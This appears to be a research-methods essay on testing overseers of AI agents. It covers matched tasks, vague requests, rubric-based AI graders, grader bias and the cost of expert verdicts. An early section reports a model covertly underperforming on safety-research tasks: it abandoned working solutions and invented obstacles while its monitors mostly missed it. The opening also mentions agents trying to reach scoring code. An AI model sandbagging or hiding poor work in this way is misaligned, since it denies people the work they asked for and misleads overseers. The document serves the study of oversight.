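Experimenters can reduce the risk by keeping answers and scoring code on a separate machine and grading a clean copy of the work, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 now does. They should also log every attempt to reach the scoring. The log shows which episodes included an attempt, so the experiment can also measure whether the overseer noticed it.

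### Matched tasks

Experimenters sometimes can't tell whether an agent misbehaved in a particular episode but can still find out that it misbehaves on average. They do this by giving it *matched tasks*, which require the same work but differ in one detail that shouldn't affect how well the agent does it.

OpenAI used this method in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), after staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making models more capable. If the tasks were otherwise equivalent, the model left undone more than a third of what it would have completed without the safety framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so it is less likely that the safety versions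 were simply harder.

An overseer could not have detected this from any single episode. Suppose each episode has ten items and the model completes each one independently at these rates. It would complete nothing in 35% of the safety episodes and 17% of the others. An overseer who saw an empty result, and knew that the two framings were equally common, could be only 67% sure that it came from a safety task. Even if it did, most of these failures would have happened anyway, because the model fails on most items under either framing.

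The average is much more informative. With 100 items under each framing, the 6-point gap has a standard error of nearly 5 points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 items each, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Items from the same episode tend to succeed or fail together, so a real experiment would need more items.

Although the gap was reliable, OpenAI did not find its exact cause. It found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The problem was that the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

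Matched tasks can test overseers as well as agents. The experimenter removes the framing from the record of each episode and asks the overseer how likely it is that the agent held back. An overseer who can detect this behaviour should give higher estimates, on average, for episodes from the safety tasks. The experimenter can measure that difference without knowing whether the agent held back in any one episode. However, the agent's words may reveal the framing, so the experimenter also has to check that the overseer isn't just recognising safety research.

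## Experiments that vary how much the instructions say

In OpenAI's matched tasks, the two versions of a request differed in a detail that shouldn't have affected the work. Other experiments use *underspecified instructions*, which leave open a choice that matters to the person who gave them. These experiments are relevant to any test of an overseer who judges open-ended work, because the right verdict depends on what the person asked for, and people often don't say everything they want.

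### One request, two fair verdicts

Suppose a shop has a table of 10,000 customers, with columns for name, email address, phone number and postal address. In 2,600 rows at least one field is blank, and 400 of those rows have no email address. The manager tells an agent to "remove the incomplete records". The agent deletes all 2,600 rows and reports that it has finished.

Two people judge the result. One accepts it because the agent removed exactly the records with a blank field, which are incomplete in the ordinary sense. The other knows that the shop uses the table to send a newsletter, and rejects the work because the agent deleted 2,200 customers whom the shop could still email. Neither judge has missed anything. They agree about which rows the agent deleted, and one more sentence from the manager would probably have led them to the same verdict.

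The manager's purpose can make the same work acceptable or not:

| Situation | Request | What the agent deleted | What the manager wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request, wrong work | "Delete the rows with no email address" | Rows with no phone number | To lose only the rows with no email address |
| Open request, reasonable choice | "Remove the incomplete records" | Every row with a blank field | Some clean rows for testing new software |
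| Open request, unwanted choice | "Remove the incomplete records" | Every row with a blank field | To keep everyone the shop could email |

In both open cases, the request and the work are identical, so an overseer who sees nothing else can't tell the cases apart. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs agents to check whether "a real user [would] genuinely be satisfied" with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. An overseer can use the same test but will often have to guess the answer.

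The agent's report to the manager also matters. Sun and colleagues point out that dropping incomplete records can change which population an analysis describes, so the choice may be reasonable but still need the user's judgement. If the agent had kept a copy of the table and mentioned that 2,200 of the deleted customers had email addresses, the manager could have corrected the mistake in a minute.

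### GDPval with less context

GDPval's requests are unusually clear. Its expert graders rated about 89% of the tasks as well specified, 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. This clarity was deliberate. Every task was reviewed at least three times, and in one review a member of the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could do the task with the context provided. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what a task involves often takes effort in real life.

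The experts' 71% agreement rate therefore comes mostly from clear requests, and vaguer ones would probably lower it. Suppose that in 30% of tasks the verdict depends on which of two readings a judge adopts, and each judge is equally likely to adopt either. Two judges would then agree on half of those tasks and 71% of the rest, so overall agreement would fall to about 65%. An experimenter could easily overlook that 6-point drop, even though 30% of the verdicts would depend on how the judge read the request.

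Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on shortened prompts, which averaged 42% of the original length. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 had to figure these out without asking anyone. Expert graders judged its output worse than with the full prompts, and it had particular trouble working out the context. The researchers used an earlier set of tasks, so the scores aren't comparable with GDPval's main results.

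The decline may have two causes. GPT-5 probably did some of the work badly because it lacked information. It could also have lost some comparisons by making a sensible choice that differed from the one in the human version, which presumably came from the professional who wrote the request and knew everything the short prompt left out. A win rate against the human version can't separate these causes.

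### Shortened bug reports and a simulated user

Software tests make the effect of missing details easier to measure. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The summaries were meant to convey the general problem without enough detail to solve it, and on average they kept about 18% of the original words.

GPT-4o also played the user who had reported the issue. This simulated user had the full text of the issue, hints from the developers' discussion and the names of the files that needed changing. It answered questions only from that material and otherwise said that it didn't have the information. The benchmark's hidden tests determined whether the issue had been resolved.

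Six models each worked in three settings: with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus up to three exchanges with the user. The instructions for the last setting stated that details were missing and that the agent should ask for them. Every model solved significantly more issues when it could ask than with the summary alone (up to 74% more), but none did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89% of its full-issue score, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

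Agents found it much harder to notice the gap without being told. In another experiment, agents received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking.

| Model and encouragement | Asked when given the summary | Asked when given the full issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, mild | 56% | 8% |
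| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mild | 43% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, mild or strong | 0% | 0% |

Strong encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 more selective, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything. These models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The design is still useful because it includes complete requests, without which Llama's 94% would look like excellent judgement.

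The summaries mostly remove facts about a bug, such as error messages and code samples, whereas vague issues written by real users tend to include more of these. An agent can often recover such facts by reproducing the error, but it can't discover from the customer table that the manager is planning a newsletter. *Ambig-SWE* is therefore stronger evidence about missing information than about unstated preferences. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose not to use naturally vague issues because nobody has verified complete versions of them, so they couldn't measure how much the missing details would have helped.

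In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) also used a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified in which agents could question a user. They divided the work between two agents, one that watched for missing information and one that edited the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, an agent that couldn't ask questions solved 54.8%. The percentages in the article imply the following counts.

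| What the two-agent system did | Tasks | Solved by the agent that couldn't ask | Solved by the two-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at least one question | 344 | 153 | 227 |
| Asked nothing | 156 | 121 | 120 |
| Total | 500 | 274 | 347 |

The whole gain came from tasks where the system asked a question, and it lost almost nothing by staying silent on the others. An agent that couldn't ask still solved more than half of the shortened issues here, so an issue with missing details can still contain everything the agent needs. This is a problem for the earlier detection test, which counts silence about any shortened issue as a mistake.

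However, some of those 274 solutions may have come from memory. OpenAI found that models could reproduce human fixes from this benchmark, and an agent that remembers a fix will look as if it has inferred what the user wanted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen 3 Coder correctly guess how a program should interpret two-digit years by appealing to general standards, while exploring little of the code. It may have known the standards, or it may have remembered the fix.

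The share of tasks solved also doesn't measure how much the questions burden the user. Kimi K2.6 matched Claude's 69.4% in the two-agent system, but it averaged 8.71 questions per task, while Claude averaged 3.06 on the tasks where it asked anything. A simulated user answers every question, but a busy manager might stop replying. Agents can also ask too little. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests a rival method on a different benchmark, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often fails to ask necessary questions.

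### Preferences that emerge over many sessions

*π-Bench* (2026) omits details that are closer to what people leave unsaid at work. The benchmark has five simulated users, including a law trainee and a pharmacist, each with 20 tasks in a shared workspace. Domain experts helped build the tasks from their own routines. The initial requests leave out 524 "hidden intents", such as a preferred file format or a deadline that affects a later step.

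GPT-5.4 plays the user and knows these intents. The agent can satisfy an intent without being told, for example by following a convention from an earlier session, or it can ask a specific question about it. A general question such as "anything else?" earns no credit. If the agent does neither, the user eventually volunteers the information so that the work can continue.

The benchmark scores *proactivity* and *completeness* separately. Proactivity is the share of hidden intents that the agent satisfied or asked about before the user had to state them. Completeness is the share of checklist items that the work had met by the end.

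| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi K2.5 completed almost as much as GPT-5.4, but its user had to spell out more than half of the hidden intents. An overseer who saw only the finished files would not know this. The gap between completeness and proactivity was widest in tasks that involved handing over legal matters, where the models averaged 84.1% and 38.1%, respectively. Agents could usually draft the document, but the user had to raise missing papers and follow-up actions.

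Earlier sessions also affect what counts as a clear request. When the researchers removed the preceding sessions from groups of related tasks, proactivity on the last task fell by an average of 9.5 points, while completeness fell by 2.5. If a user explained a naming convention three weeks ago, today's request may look open when it isn't. An overseer who reads only today's session could excuse an agent for ignoring an instruction it had already received.

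The proactivity score doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, and it gives the same credit for a lucky guess as for a good question. Every hidden intent is something the user wants, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent recognises when any reasonable choice would do. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, but it also played the user and graded the open-ended items, which might have favoured it. However, audits by experts and other models disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgements they checked.

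### Misread requests and missed faults

These experiments test agents, but unclear requests cause a further problem when an experiment tests overseers. Suppose two overseers each judge 100 pieces of work, and experts supply the reference verdicts. Twenty of the requests have two fair readings that lead to opposite verdicts. Alice never misses a fault but reads only 10 of those 20 requests as the experts do. Ben reads every request as the experts do but misses the fault in 10 pieces of work. Both match the reference verdict 90% of the time.

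A model that points out faults might help Ben, but Alice needs a sentence of clarification from the person who made the request. The score can't show which kind of mistake an overseer made, so it can't show why an oversight method worked. For example, an AI critic that happens to read vague requests as the experts do could raise Alice's score to 100% without finding any fault she had missed. In training, such a critic might teach an agent the experts' habits but do little to make its work more reliable.

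Experimenters can separate the two problems by asking overseers to state how sure they are of what the person wanted and, separately, how sure they are that the work does it. Suri, Mathur and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, between uncertainty about what the user wants and uncertainty in the model's own predictions. If an overseer is 95% sure that the agent deleted every row with a blank field, but only 50% sure that the manager wanted this, the experimenter learns far more from those two figures than from a rejection.

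The experimenter can also give a random half of the overseers a short note explaining what the requester wanted. If 80% of verdicts match the reference without the note and 88% match with it, unclear requests probably account for much of the 8-point difference. Some of the difference may instead arise because an overseer who reads about the newsletter in the note also learns to check the email column.

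### Remedies and their costs

Experimenters can deal with unclear requests in at least five ways, and each changes what the experiment measures.

| Remedy | In the customer example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller instructions | The manager asks the agent to delete only rows with no email address | The task is easier and less realistic |
| A written private intent | The manager records the purpose beforehand, and only the judges read it | The agent may fail for not guessing it |
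| An available requester | The agent can ask the manager which fields matter | It takes a person's time, or needs a realistic simulation |
| A "should have asked" verdict | Judges can say that the agent should have checked before deleting anything | Judges need a standard for when a question is worthwhile |
| Several accepted answers | Judges accept either reading of "incomplete" | Someone has to list the readings, and one may not suit the manager |

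Fuller instructions are best for testing whether overseers can find errors. They also prevent some of the unfairness that engineers found in software tests with unstated requirements. But they remove the judgement calls that make everyday work hard to oversee, so a good result may not carry over to one-line requests.

Having the requester privately write down what they want keeps the request itself short and adds only a few sentences of writing per task. The requester has to write this note before seeing the work, because people revise their wishes when they see a result. Like AgentMonBench's list of deleted requirements, the note can't cover every choice the agent might face, so judges will still sometimes have to guess what the requester wanted.

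If the requester is available to answer questions, the overseer should see the whole exchange. Otherwise, an agent that deleted all 2,600 rows with the manager's approval will look reckless. Agents may also use this access poorly. Trinh, Luu and colleagues report that coding agents with full information solved 80% to 90% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but at most about 30% when they had partial information and a tool for asking a person. In *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), where agents build websites, fewer than 40% of clarifications identified a hidden requirement, whichever model was asking.

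A "should have asked" verdict is fairer to an agent that had no way of knowing the answer, but it needs a standard for when to ask. One possibility is to compare the time a question takes with the expected time lost by guessing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager wants to keep everyone with an email address, and asking would take two minutes of the manager's time. If the agent overwrites the only copy and recovering the data takes an hour, guessing wastes 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If it keeps a backup that takes five minutes to restore, guessing wastes 1.5 minutes on average, and it can reasonably go ahead and report what it did.

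Without such a standard, experimenters may penalise harmless assumptions. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. One model asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while another sorted the items by ID in ascending order. The benchmark counts the second response as a failure, although many people would have been happy with it, and reversing the order would have taken seconds.

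Experimenters also need to count useless questions. *HiL-Bench*, the benchmark behind Trinh and colleagues' figures, combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of gaps the agent asked about, using the same F1 formula as AgentMonBench. An agent that never asks scores zero, one that asks ten questions to uncover three of a task's four gaps scores 0.43, and one that uncovers the same three with four questions scores 0.75.

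Accepting several answers works well when only a few are acceptable. But a task with ten open choices and two reasonable options per choice has 1,024 combinations, too many to write a reference answer for each one. Judges can instead decide which choices matter to the requester and accept any reasonable option for the rest.

For most oversight experiments, a private intent written in advance seems the best trade-off, provided that judges can also record that the agent should have asked. They would then reject the deletion of 2,200 reachable customers without treating the agent as having misread a clear instruction. An overseer who accepted the work would lose credit for missing a risky assumption, but not for being unaware of a newsletter that nobody had mentioned.

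## Rubrics and AI graders in place of experts

A judge who knows what the requester wanted gives a fairer verdict but doesn't reach it any faster. Researchers who can't afford to have an expert judge every piece of work usually split the judgement into the criteria of a rubric and have an AI grader apply them.

### Grading a replication item by item

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the researchers designed a grading procedure that a model could carry out.

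For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its original authors to write a rubric listing what a replication had to achieve. They kept dividing each requirement until an expert who knew the paper could check every item in less than 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 items, and they weighted each item by importance. The agent was given the paper and some clarifications by its authors, but not the rubric. When it finished, the researchers ran its code on a clean machine to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in. An AI grader then passed or failed each item after reading the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files.

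One of the papers forecasts which examples a language model will forget how to answer after further training. The table paraphrases three items from its rubric. The weights and verdicts are invented.

| Item | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote code that obtains the model's answers to the test questions and scores them | 1 | Pass |
| The code tested a simplified forecasting method in every set-up and recorded the scores | 1 | Pass |
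| The scores show that the simplified method forecasts worse in every set-up | 2 | Fail |

This group scores (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2), or 50%. If its weight is 3, and a second group that scored 75% has a weight of 2, the total is (3 × 50% + 2 × 75%) / 5, or 60%.

An attempt can therefore score 60% without reproducing a main finding. That is fine for the benchmark's purpose, which was to measure partial progress. An oversight experiment that needs accept-or-reject verdicts must also specify which items are essential, as FrontierCode does with its blockers.

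Starace and colleagues compared several graders with human verdicts on attempts at five papers. The grader they chose, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, judged about 83% of the items correctly. Its errors could still bias scores over hundreds of items. If it misjudges 17% of passes and 17% of failures, an attempt that meets 20% of the requirements will score about 30%, and one that meets 80% will score about 70%, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to about 40.

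### Agreement about facts

Newer graders do much better when the criteria are factual. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) collects 200 professional tasks that depend on drawings, scans, charts and maps. In a similar, publicly released task, an analyst has to rank a city's council buildings for rooftop solar panels. Experts wrote an average of 71 criteria per task, each stating the expected value or feature. The grader, GPT-6 Luna, can therefore check a report or spreadsheet without the files the agent worked from. It views the pages as images and runs code to inspect details such as formulas.

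To test the grader, three experts independently applied the criteria to one piece of work for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. Two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and the grader matched an expert 96.2% of the time. Singh and colleagues expected this close agreement because the criteria are objective checks. They left out the criteria with the lowest weights and some that high-scoring work had passed, so the figures may not hold for the full rubrics.

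The grader was more likely to miss a fault than to flag one that wasn't there. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed. If errors are independent, that 2.1% rate gives flawless work only about a 22% chance of passing all 71 criteria. Experimenters who accept only perfect scores should have an expert recheck work that fails just a few items.

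Splitting a judgement into narrow questions can help even when the subject is less clear-cut. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health advice from AI, and a model selects those relevant to each question. They compared the verdicts with those of six experts who were not on the panel that developed the criteria. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing grader that applied general principles. Agreement was perfect on questions about health data and lowest, at 0.657, on requests for explanations.

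### Agreement about overall quality

GDPval's AI grader has the harder task of judging which of two pieces of finished work is better. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than two experts agreed with each other. The gap in accuracy is probably larger, since the simple model of expert error described earlier implies that the grader is right about 74% of the time and an expert about 82%. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the AI couldn't grade them reliably.

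In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), agents had an hour to reproduce a single figure from a paper, usually on a smaller scale. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric with five broad dimensions, including whether the experiment tested what the paper described and whether the agent had acted with integrity. A grader based on GPT-5.5 scored each dimension from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores.

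Across two studies, 20 researchers who had or were studying for a PhD supplied 117 rankings of the agents' attempts, using their own judgement of what a faithful replication should look like. Falck and colleagues measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.30 between two researchers and 0.19 between a researcher and the grader. If there were no ties, two researchers put a pair of attempts in the same order 65% of the time, and a researcher and the grader about 60% of the time. These figures are probably lower than usual, because the studies used tasks on which two versions of the grader disagreed most.

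Research plans are harder still to judge, since nobody has carried them out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used models to extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, then trained a model to write plans that met the rubrics. For 100 of the goals, three experts compared a plan by the trained model with one by the original model. GPT-5-Thinking's verdicts matched the experts' majority verdict 75% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74% and Claude 4 Sonnet's 50%.

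The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time but were unanimous on only 33 goals. If each expert had chosen at random, with a 70% chance of picking the trained model's plan, they would have been unanimous on about 37. Tied scores may explain some of the shortfall. The result is still decent evidence that training improved the plans on average, but it shows little agreement about which particular plans were better.

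On TASTE, models have to predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 60% right, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. The test dates from August 2026, so newer models may do better.

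The measures in the next table differ, so only large gaps between rows mean much.

| Study | What the grader decides | Agreement between experts | Grader's agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Whether work has a stated value or feature | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of finished work is better | 71% | 66% |
| Falck and colleagues | Which replication is better | 65% | 60% |
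| Goel and colleagues | Which research plan is more useful | Unanimous on 33 of 100 goals | 50% to 75% |
| Baig and colleagues | Which research proposal is better | 77% (after filtering) | 60% |

Agreement is high for checkable facts and much lower for overall quality, both between experts and between experts and graders. Part of the difference could come from the models, since GPT-6 Luna is newer than the other graders, but agreement also varies within a single study that uses the same models throughout. Goel and colleagues count a rubric item as met only if the plan also satisfies seven general guidelines. Their three models agreed fairly well on whether a plan covered everything the item asked for (kappa of 0.57 to 0.63), but much less on whether it was well justified or had overlooked flaws (kappa below 0.35). Experimenters most need a reliable grader for overlooked flaws, because finding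 them is a large part of an overseer's job.

The comparison with human experts is less clear. The models agreed with the experts 78% to 84% of the time about which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time about which was clearer to carry out. Goel and colleagues attribute the gap to the first question being more objective. However, the trained model won on that question much more often, which makes agreement by chance more likely, and the gap largely disappears in the kappa values, which correct for this.

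### Finding agreement or creating it

A rubric can help experts discover that they agree. For example, narrow questions about specific parts of a proposal should prevent many of the disagreements in TASTE that came from misreading or missing information.

But a rubric can also create agreement by settling disputed questions before the grading starts. Every expert might accept the three verdicts in the replication example, but if the last item had a weight of 6 instead of 2, the group's score would be 25% instead of 50%. Fixed weights would similarly hide the researchers' disagreements in TASTE about how much novelty or feasibility should count.

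One way to tell the difference is to compare rubric scores with the overall judgement of experts who use their own standards. For MKA, the grader's total scores had a correlation of 0.966 with the experts' totals. But both totals came from the same criteria, so the correlation doesn't show that the criteria capture what makes the work good.

Falck and colleagues made the more demanding comparison, running their grader both with its rubrics and with general instructions like those given to the human researchers. Two runs of the grader put a pair of attempts in the same order about 83% of the time with the rubrics, compared with 73% with the general instructions. The grader's agreement with the researchers rose only from about 58% to 60%. Consistency is valuable when the scores are used to train a model, which was the main purpose here, but it isn't evidence that a verdict is right.

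Rubrics also leave out faults that their writers didn't foresee. A report loses no points for an invented statistic if no criterion covers it. The writers can add a general item such as "no overlooked flaws", but graders then have to make the kind of judgement they disagree on.

It therefore makes sense for an oversight experiment to give the factual items to an AI grader and the contested ones to experts, and to report the two scores separately. Two experts could also independently write rubrics for the same task. If the two rubrics rank the same pieces of work very differently, we can learn little about quality from the high agreement on their items.

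### Graders that share the overseer's errors

Random mistakes by an AI grader make good and bad overseers look more alike, just as an unreliable expert's mistakes do. In oversight experiments, the overseer often also has help from a model, and if that model resembles the grader, the overseer can score well by accepting mistakes that both models make.

Suppose an AI grader supplies the reference verdicts on 100 reports and wrongly approves 10 faulty ones. Without help, an overseer judges 80 of the 100 reports correctly, including 8 of the 10 that the grader got wrong. The overseer then gets help from an AI critic that misses the same faults as the grader. As a result, the overseer catches only 1 of those 10 and does as well as before on the other 90.

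| | Reports judged correctly | Matches with the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 80 | 74 |
| Overseer with the critic | 73 | 81 |

The critic has made the overseer worse, but the experiment records an improvement of 7 points. More reports would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Some evidence suggests that graders favour work by related models. GDPval's grader is based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed less with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Some models in CoworkerBench were also lenient towards agents running on the same model.

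Training against a grader makes the problem worse. Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday on their grader's scores. The same grader then rated Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from fields outside Faraday's training. In a separate study of 41 cases where the grader strongly favored Faraday, people preferred it to both rivals in 29. That is well above chance, but Falck and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

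One precaution is to choose a grader from a different company than the models it judges or assists. Singh and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used an OpenAI grader to avoid favouring Google's models. They saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI's models either, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four tested. This is weak evidence, because Astra might have scored even lower with another grader.

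Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. The three models that Goel and colleagues compared with experts each came from a different company. They agreed with the experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts decided that a plan didn't meet a rubric item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts decided that it did. All three models were stricter than the experts, so replacing one with another wouldn't have removed the difference. The experts may have been too lenient, since they tended to accept items that a plan addressed imperfectly.

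### Checking the grader against experts

The best defence is to compare the grader's verdicts with experts' verdicts on a random sample of the work. The experts shouldn't see the grader's verdicts before giving their own, to avoid confirmation bias. They should judge the work as a whole as well as by the rubric, or they will miss the same unforeseen faults as the grader.

The error rate applies to the rest of the experiment only if the sample is random. Singh and colleagues filtered their criteria, and Falck and colleagues picked tasks on which graders disagreed. Both groups had sensible reasons, but neither method produces an error rate that applies to a whole benchmark.

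This check can show how often the grader is wrong and whether it is too strict or too lenient. It can also reveal the circular effect if the experimenter looks at the overseers' verdicts on the same sample. In the example above, experts who check 200 reports should find about 20 that the grader wrongly approved. An overseer working alone would also approve about 4 of those 20, and one with the critic about 18. That difference is clear, whereas the fall in overall accuracy from 80% to 73% could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

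Rare faults are harder to catch. If one report in 100 contains a dangerous error and the grader misses every one, a random sample of 100 reports has a 37% chance of containing no such report. Planted defects can help if they resemble natural faults. The expert check also cannot detect an error that the experts share with the grader, because both will give the same wrong verdict.

A check can also go out of date. Goel and colleagues trained their model on verdicts from a copy of its original version, and monitored progress with a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet. The two graders' scores rose together until about step 120, after which the weaker grader's scores kept rising and the stronger grader's no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. A check at step 100 would have found nothing wrong, so experts need to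 repeat it after any further training against the grader.

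## Judging time, cost and statistical power

Expert time constrains almost every design described so far, because experts supply the reference verdicts, check the AI graders or confirm that planted defects are real. Several research groups have measured how long an expert takes to reach a verdict.

### What a verdict costs

The most detailed figures come from GDPval, where Patwardhan and colleagues used monitoring software to time the experts. Assessing a piece of work took an average of 109 minutes, while producing it took a professional 404 minutes. At the median US wage for each occupation, assessing the work costs $86 and producing it costs $361.

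The real cost was probably higher, since people with 14 years' experience earn more than the median. But the 109 minutes covers only an expert's first grading of a given task, when the request and reference files were new. Grading a second piece of work on the same task should take less time.

Short texts take less time to judge, but disagreement uses up much of the time saved. The proposals in TASTE were about 280 words long. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes rating proposals and 60 minutes discussing them. Four researchers worked on each of the 45 prompts, for a total of 90 hours. Baig and colleagues obtained 92 usable comparisons, so each one took nearly an hour of expert time.

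The time needed to judge agents' work varies with what the judge has to find. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that AI judges had flagged in records of agents' work, which took about 20 minutes for a customer-service record and 30 for one involving code. Experts in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) needed an average of 68 minutes to compare two plans for testing an agent, along with the code for each. *MAADBench* (2026) calculates the annotation time for several existing collections of agent records. In one, each record took a total of 115 minutes, about 35 for a first annotator and 20 for each of four people who verified the result. Another collection took 84.3 hours for 184 records, or about 27 minutes each.

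Pay varies even more. *MAADBench* assumes $20 an hour, so the 115 minutes cost $38. *TRACER* (2026) paid 50 RMB (about $7) an hour to trained annotators without specialist knowledge. Falck and colleagues paid researchers £150 for each ranking of three or six replication attempts, with bonuses of £125 after the fifth and eighth rankings. Overseers need paying too. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers in the study of confirmation bias earned at least $17.50 per question.

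### How many verdicts an experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI critic raises overseers' accuracy from 70% to 80%. They give the critic to a random half of the overseers, and each overseer judges one episode. The researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none. They also want 80% *statistical power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of episodes they need in each group is roughly

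n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' accuracies, and 7.85 follows from the chosen risk and power. With perfect reference verdicts, n is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290.

Suppose the reference verdict on each episode comes from one expert who is right 82% of the time, roughly the accuracy that GDPval's agreement rate implies under the simple model of expert error. Overseers with true accuracies of 70% and 80% would match this expert about 63% and 69% of the time. The gap between the overseers shrinks to 6.5 points, and n rises to about 830 because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

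The two groups together therefore need about 1,660 expert verdicts. At GDPval's averages, these would cost $143,000 and take 3,000 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Paying overseers $17.50 per verdict would add $29,000.

A smaller experiment, with 100 episodes per group and one expert for each, would have only a 16% chance of detecting the 10-point improvement. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the critic would have to raise accuracy from 70% to about 97%. A null result from an experiment of this size is very weak evidence that an oversight method doesn't work.

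These figures assume that each episode has one right verdict, that experts are equally reliable on every episode, and that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the overseers' mistakes. The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight. If the researchers care mainly about overseers who approve faulty work, only the faulty episodes count towards the 830.

### One expert per episode or three

Researchers can improve the reference verdicts by asking three experts about each episode and taking the majority view. If the experts make mistakes independently, this widens the visible gap from 6.5 points to 8.4. The researchers then need only about 460 episodes per group, but the number of expert verdicts per group rises from 830 to 1,380.

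Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, explain why collecting several verdicts on the same episode is usually a poor use of money. Their paper is about comparing two classifiers, which are systems that sort items into two classes, and an overseer who accepts or rejects work does the same job. Having three experts judge each episode, rather than one, makes the visible gap about 1.3 times as large here, and could never make it more than 1.5 times as large. Spreading the same three verdicts over three episodes reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Dorner and Hardt prove that one verdict per item is best when the budget is large enough, and they found no exception when they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings for smaller budgets.

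However, they assume that additional items cost almost nothing. An episode of agent work can be expensive, because someone has to write the task, run the agent and pay an overseer. If this costs c times as much as one expert verdict, the total for each group, in units of one verdict's cost, is 830 × (1 + c) with one expert and 460 × (3 + c) with three. The two are equal when c is about 1.5, which is $129 at GDPval's prices. Three experts are therefore worth paying for only if an episode costs more than that before the verdicts are included. Paying an overseer $17.50 adds far less than that, but writing a new seven-hour professional task for every episode would easily exceed it.

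Asking two experts first, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same majority verdict as asking all three, at lower cost. If the first two agree 71% of the time, this takes an average of 2.29 verdicts per episode.

| Experts per episode | Episodes per group | Expert verdicts per group | Expert cost, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 830 | 830 | $143,000 |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 460 | 1,050 | $181,000 |
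| Three | 460 | 1,380 | $237,000 |

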